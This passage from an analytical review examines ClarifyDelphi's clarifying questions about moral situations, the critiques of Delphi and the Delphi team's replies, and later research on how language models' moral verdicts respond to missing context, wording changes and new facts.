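The paper includes a sample of 15 questions that ClarifyDelphi asked about everyday situations. The best ones ask about a detail the description leaves out. For "using your money how you see fit", it asks what the person is doing with the money, since they could be supporting a relative or gambling away the rent. For "being out after curfew", it asks whether the person is allowed to be out, as a nurse on a night shift might be.

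About a third of the questions in the sample are poor. "Paying more when you are able to because you make more" is about income, but ClarifyDelphi asks "What are you making?" When someone opens their car door carefully in a parking lot, it asks "Are you aware of what is inside your car?" When someone agrees to go out with a person who bullied them, it asks "Why are they bullying you?", as if the bullying were still going on. Asking whether the bully has apologized would be more useful. For smoking in one's own home, it asks "What are the risks?", which only calls for general knowledge. Asking who else lives there would bring out a fact about the case.

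Other questions are sensible but unlikely to change a verdict. When someone apologizes for doing something wrong, ClarifyDelphi asks what they did. The answer would be new information, but it is hard to think of one that would make the apology wrong. Such questions could help explain why so many questions passed the first round of ratings while fewer than half had an answer that would change the verdict.

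ClarifyDelphi tends to ask its most straightforward questions about vague situations. It asks a "what" question about 60% of the situations that contain the word "something". Its "why" questions mostly concern the motives of the person acting. For example, when Ben tells Maggie that he is traveling alone, it asks why he is traveling alone. It seldom asks what the other person thinks, although the team gave workers "What does your sister think about this?" as an example question. This is a gap because whether an act is acceptable often depends on consent.

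In the longer exchanges, the second question is not always better than the first. When the situation is stealing money from one's parents, ClarifyDelphi asks how and then how much. The amount affects how serious the theft is, but neither answer is likely to make the theft acceptable. A motive might, for instance if the parents had withheld money the child needed for medicine. ClarifyDelphi doesn't ask for a motive in either turn, whereas the simple "why" method would have asked in the first.

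ClarifyDelphi does better in the exchange about being judgmental. It asks how the person is being judgmental, is told that they are judging someone silently, and then asks what the other person is doing. The answer to that last question could well change the verdict. But when someone says they are being mindful of their health by working out, it asks what the benefits of working out are. As with the question about the risks of smoking, the answer would be the same for anybody.

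### What the team did not test

The evaluation did not test whether real users' answers lead to better verdicts. The raters imagined their answers, and the answers that reversed Delphi's verdicts came from a model. In a direct test, people would describe situations they know well and then answer ClarifyDelphi's questions. Researchers would compare Delphi's verdicts before and after those answers with the verdicts of people who had read a full account. Other participants could answer "why" questions or write a longer description, to show whether ClarifyDelphi's choice of question makes a difference.

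The 25% flip rate cannot replace such a test because it comes from pairs of opposing answers, while a user has one true answer, which will often be unremarkable. A flip may also be a mistake, since a badly worded fusion could change Delphi's correct verdict on the bare situation to a wrong one, and the flip would still count in ClarifyDelphi's favor.

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that ClarifyDelphi represents only Western, mainly US, views. They also note that Delphi has limited cultural awareness and makes inconsistent predictions. These limits affect ClarifyDelphi's questions as well as Delphi's verdicts. For example, Delphi doesn't account for the Indian custom against eating with the left hand, so a question about which hand someone used would probably earn little reward, and ClarifyDelphi would be unlikely to learn to ask it. The team released the model for research only and says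 it should not be used to give advice.

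## Objections to Delphi and later work on missing context, 2021 to 2026

The public demonstration of Delphi went online in October 2021 and soon attracted criticism, much of it about particular answers. *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Verge* covered it, and a TechRadar headline said the chatbot had justified sacrificing colonists to create a biological weapon if it created jobs. Better training data might prevent such an answer, but in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues raised objections that would apply even if Delphi's answers improved. Their *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) broadened the argument, calling any model that generates moral judgments from text "unsafe at any accuracy".

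### Judging situations in a vacuum

Talat and colleagues also object that Delphi has only the words a user types, which is the problem ClarifyDelphi tries to solve. They doubt that anyone can say in advance which other facts a moral decision requires. Even a full description may not be enough, they argue, citing an experiment by Kathryn Francis and colleagues in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing.

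ClarifyDelphi partly answers this objection, because it needs no fixed list of relevant facts and lets the user supply what is missing. But the user's reply adds only a few words of text, and Delphi's verdicts still determined which facts ClarifyDelphi learned to ask about.

Some of those facts have little to do with morality. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, although this is unhealthy rather than unethical. A question about allergies would therefore probably earn a high reward. If prejudice led Delphi to rate an act as worse when a homeless person did it, a question about who did it would also score well.

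### Verdicts, averages and responsibility

Delphi's makers call it a descriptive model. Talat and colleagues reply that a descriptive study would report who holds which opinions, as a survey does, whereas Delphi produces a moral judgment on any act a user types in. Calling an act wrong means saying that people ought not to do it, so Delphi's output reinforces norms whatever its makers intend.

The disagreement is about whether predicting a moral judgment amounts to making one. Delphi outputs judgments such as "It's rude", rather than factual claims such as "Most of these crowdworkers would call this rude", which researchers could check by asking them. Different wording would help, and the demonstration did carry a warning against using its output as advice, but a single verdict still hides any division of opinion that a survey could show. ClarifyDelphi does not resolve this objection. It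 may even make the verdict seem more like personal advice, because it first asks about the user's own case.

The critics also reject the idea that averaging many opinions leads to moral truth. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average was very close to the true weight, which anyone could check. Moral judgments can't be checked by measurement, and majorities have often been wrong. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share. A model trained on those people's judgments could reproduce their prejudice. Societies stopped accepting slavery because some people argued against the common view, and a model that reproduces the common view gives dissenters no way to argue with it.

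ClarifyDelphi lets users add facts but not dispute norms. Someone who missed a cousin's wedding could explain that they were ill, and the verdict might change. If they replied instead that nobody is obliged to attend a cousin's wedding, the fusion model would have to treat this as another fact about the situation.

Talat and colleagues object to using average opinion as a moral standard, but they accept that a representative collection of judgments could help researchers describe a population's views. Average opinion might also help a newcomer to the United States learn what people there consider rude.

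Finally, they ask who is responsible for a verdict. The crowdworkers could answer for their own judgments, but they do not control the new ones that Delphi derives from them, and no single person holds the resulting set of views. If a company built such a model into an autonomous system, people harmed by a decision might find it hard to challenge, even where they have a legal right to do so, as they do in some cases under the European Union's data protection regulation. ClarifyDelphi spreads responsibility further by adding more models and the user's replies. The questions and replies show which fact came just before a change of verdict, which could help someone contest the verdict, but Delphi gives no reason for the change.

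Talat and colleagues would rather see machine learning assist people who make their own decisions. They compare it to a seat belt, which prevents injuries without understanding ethics. ClarifyDelphi's question model could perhaps play this role without Delphi's verdicts. A question such as "Who did you offer it to?" might help a person think about their own case and reach their own conclusion. The choice of question would still reflect Delphi's opinions, but the user could ignore the question.

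### The Delphi team's reply

In the journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues stand by Delphi's descriptive aim and their choice to train it on examples instead of rules. They argue that machines struggle to apply abstract rules that conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and that researchers who write the rules build in more of their own values than researchers who collect other people's judgments.

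Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's approach to a procedure Rawls proposed in 1951. Rawls later changed it because he came to think that principles of justice should correct common opinion as well as draw on it, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only the part of this method that starts from common opinion, and that it can absorb its annotators' prejudices.

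This concedes much of the objection to averaging. If annotators share a prejudice, a purely descriptive model that reproduces it is accurate, so calling the result an error requires an outside standard. The team used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as that standard. They combined 38 rights with 213 social groups to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105 statements. The rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or social class, including poor and homeless people. Disagreement fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people "should have" the right, so some of the original disagreements may reflect that many people are denied these rights in practice.

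The team then tried two ways of correcting Delphi. For one, Delphi+, they took about 78,000 queries from the public demonstration, most of them about gender, race or other social identities, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. Delphi+ was trained on these corrections as well as the Norm Bank, and it disagreed with 0.7% of the human rights statements, or 0.1% when they were worded with "should". The researchers chose which subjects needed more data, but crowdworkers still supplied the judgments, so Delphi+ still averages crowdworkers' views, though with better information, and remains open to the same objection.

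Delphi-Hybrid breaks a description into parts, paraphrases it, and collects Delphi's judgment of each version. It also applies ten explicit moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". An algorithm then looks for the verdict that best fits all these judgments. Given "mass genocide for greater good", the system rates achieving a greater good as positive but still reaches a negative verdict. This method raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged trick queries from the demonstration and lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Users can trace which judgments led to the verdict, which partly meets the critics' demand for transparency.

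Neither revision asks the user for missing facts or settles who is responsible for a verdict. Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to guide people's everyday decisions. They leave theorists and the public to debate whether a better successor should do so.

### Writing the contexts instead of asking for them

Rao, Jiang and colleagues, including Pyatkin, took a different approach to missing context in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023). They trained a model to write possible contexts for an act and explain why each one matters. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because the fire is likely to burn out of control.

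Rao and colleagues criticize ClarifyDelphi for eliciting only elementary contexts, one step at a time. Their own contexts can combine several facts, as in camping in a field of dry grass. The criticism is partly fair, because ClarifyDelphi's training rewarded each question on its own. They also object that earlier work generally does not explain why a context changes a judgment, which is true of ClarifyDelphi.

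To build their dataset, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, the team had GPT-3 write 212,000 contexts with reasons. About half were poor, so the team trained a classifier, called the critic, to imitate crowdworkers' ratings and discard the bad ones. They then trained a much smaller model on the contexts that passed. This model wrote new contexts, and the team trained it again on those that remained after the critic removed bad ones and another filter removed repetitions. After further rounds, the team had 578,000 contexts, each with a reason, for 115,000 acts. People rated 85.9% of a sample of 1,000 contexts as valid.

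The comparison with larger models is less reliable. The critic model rated 86% of the final model's first-choice contexts as valid, compared with 77% for GPT-4. But the critic had also filtered the final model's training data, so the final model had learned to write contexts that the critic rates as valid. Human raters judged only 71% of its contexts valid. For GPT-3, which had no such training, the critic's figure was slightly lower than the human raters', at 53% against 56%. The paper gives no human ratings for GPT-4, so it does not establish that the small model was better. The improvement on GPT-3 is more convincing because human raters found it too.

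δ-Rules-of-Thumb avoids one of ClarifyDelphi's weaknesses. The critic learned directly from people's ratings, so Delphi no longer decides which facts matter. But like the earlier models that write weakeners, the new model cannot tell which of its contexts are true. For taking part in a chess team, the model suggested that the other members might all have been convicted of serious crimes. Rao and colleagues count this as an error because it is so unlikely, and a single question to the user would rule it out.

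### Do newer models notice what is missing?

Few researchers have tested whether language models recognize that they need more information before making a moral judgment. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) call ClarifyDelphi a "notable exception" and report two experiments. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short moral scenarios and asked which features mattered, how much and why, what the overall judgment should be, and what further information would help. Members of the public who were not ethics experts then compared pairs of answers, some from models and some from people.

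The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. Four of the six models did slightly better than laypeople at identifying missing information. Raters would prefer these models' answers an estimated 54% to 55% of the time.

For the second experiment, the team prepared 12 unpublished scenarios, removed morally loaded words and included irrelevant details. Three models now did worse than laypeople at picking out the morally relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated 41% chance of beating the human answer. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash, another of the three, did better than people at identifying missing information. Published scenarios make the task easier because their writers have already left out most irrelevant details, which people describing their own problems to a chatbot rarely do as thoroughly.

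The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each scenario but used each model's first answer, which gave the human answers an advantage. However, they helped the models by asking them outright what else they would want to know. A model that answers that question well might still give a verdict without asking anything when a user comes to it for advice.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots invite more information unprompted. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put classic dilemmas and questions about ethics to models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models often ended by asking what the user thought or whether any consideration was missing. The paper does not report how often this happened, and dilemmas such as the trolley problem come with their facts fixed.

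An open invitation like this can also fail to bring out details that ClarifyDelphi's questions try to elicit. Someone who sees nothing wrong with giving coffee to a toddler will not think to mention the child's age when asked whether anything is missing, but would reveal it if asked, "Who did you offer it to?"

### When the wording changes the verdict

A new version of ClarifyDelphi could use a current language model in place of Delphi. The reward would work only if the model's verdicts changed with the relevant facts and stayed the same when only the wording changed.

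van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested the effect of wording. They collected 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce up to 11 altered versions of each. Some had a trivial detail changed, some told the story from another point of view, and others added a persuasive remark. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault, giving about 129,000 judgments in all. In a smaller test, the researchers left the posts alone and changed the instructions.

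| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same prompt) | 8.3% |
| Trivial details or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions or set categories | 55.0% |

Small edits made no more difference than chance variation between runs, but changing the point of view altered almost a quarter of the verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. The effect of the persuasive remarks is harder to interpret, because some add relevant information, such as that the other person has behaved this way before. The remarks could also backfire, as in one post where a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes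 her anxious. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made three of the four models switch from blaming nobody to blaming him.

The 55% figure is less certain than the others because, without set categories, the models gave free-form advice and another model had to infer the verdict. When two people did the same for 100 responses, they agreed only 66% of the time. This condition still shows how much the format discourages models from withholding a verdict. Without instructions, 21% of responses to the original posts gave no verdict, compared with 2% or less in the two other formats for which the paper reports a figure. Not all of those responses were requests for more information, since some offered advice without assigning blame.

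Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found more stable verdicts in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of five models gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. This result is reassuring, but it is consistent with the Reddit study, in which small edits also had little effect. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

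These findings matter for ClarifyDelphi's method because the two descriptions behind each reward differ in wording as well as in facts. One remedy would be to average the judging model's verdicts on several paraphrases of each description, then compare the averages. This would largely cancel out the effect of wording, but it would take more computation.

### When the facts change

A judging model should also respond to the facts that matter to people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested this with 302 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule. They made the benefits of breaking it explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close. Smuggling illegal medicine may seem more acceptable if it is for one's own child. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, most by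 5 to 15 percentage points.

A survey of 132 people found shifts of a similar size, but people responded most to close relationships (12 points) and least to explicit benefits (8 points), whereas the models on average responded most to benefits and least to relationships. If such a model replaced Delphi, questions about consequences might earn too much reward and questions about relationships too little. The survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so its ranking is tentative. Sauter and Schirmer cite ClarifyDelphi when they acknowledge that their test offered two choices and no chance to ask for clarification.

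In a conversation, facts arrive one at a time. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Remarks about the weather did not affect the models' advice, while relevant new facts generally moved it in the right direction. For example, a user considering exposing a resort's unethical practices might add that they had no internet access and were leaving in two hours. Claude was the least responsive, and in dilemmas that an AI agent might face, new reasons in favor of an action barely changed its advice.

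The order of the arguments affected the models' recommendations more than it should. Swapping the order of the arguments for and against an action changed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The models gave more weight to whichever argument came last, but this effect was significant only when the arguments came in separate messages. Switching between presenting the arguments together and presenting them separately also changed the recommendation in 10% to 24% of cases.

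ClarifyDelphi's fusion model combines the facts from several turns into one description. The results of Tennant and colleagues suggest that a current chatbot might benefit from doing the same. It could ask its questions one at a time, then write out the whole situation and judge that description, so that the last answer would not count for more just because it came last.
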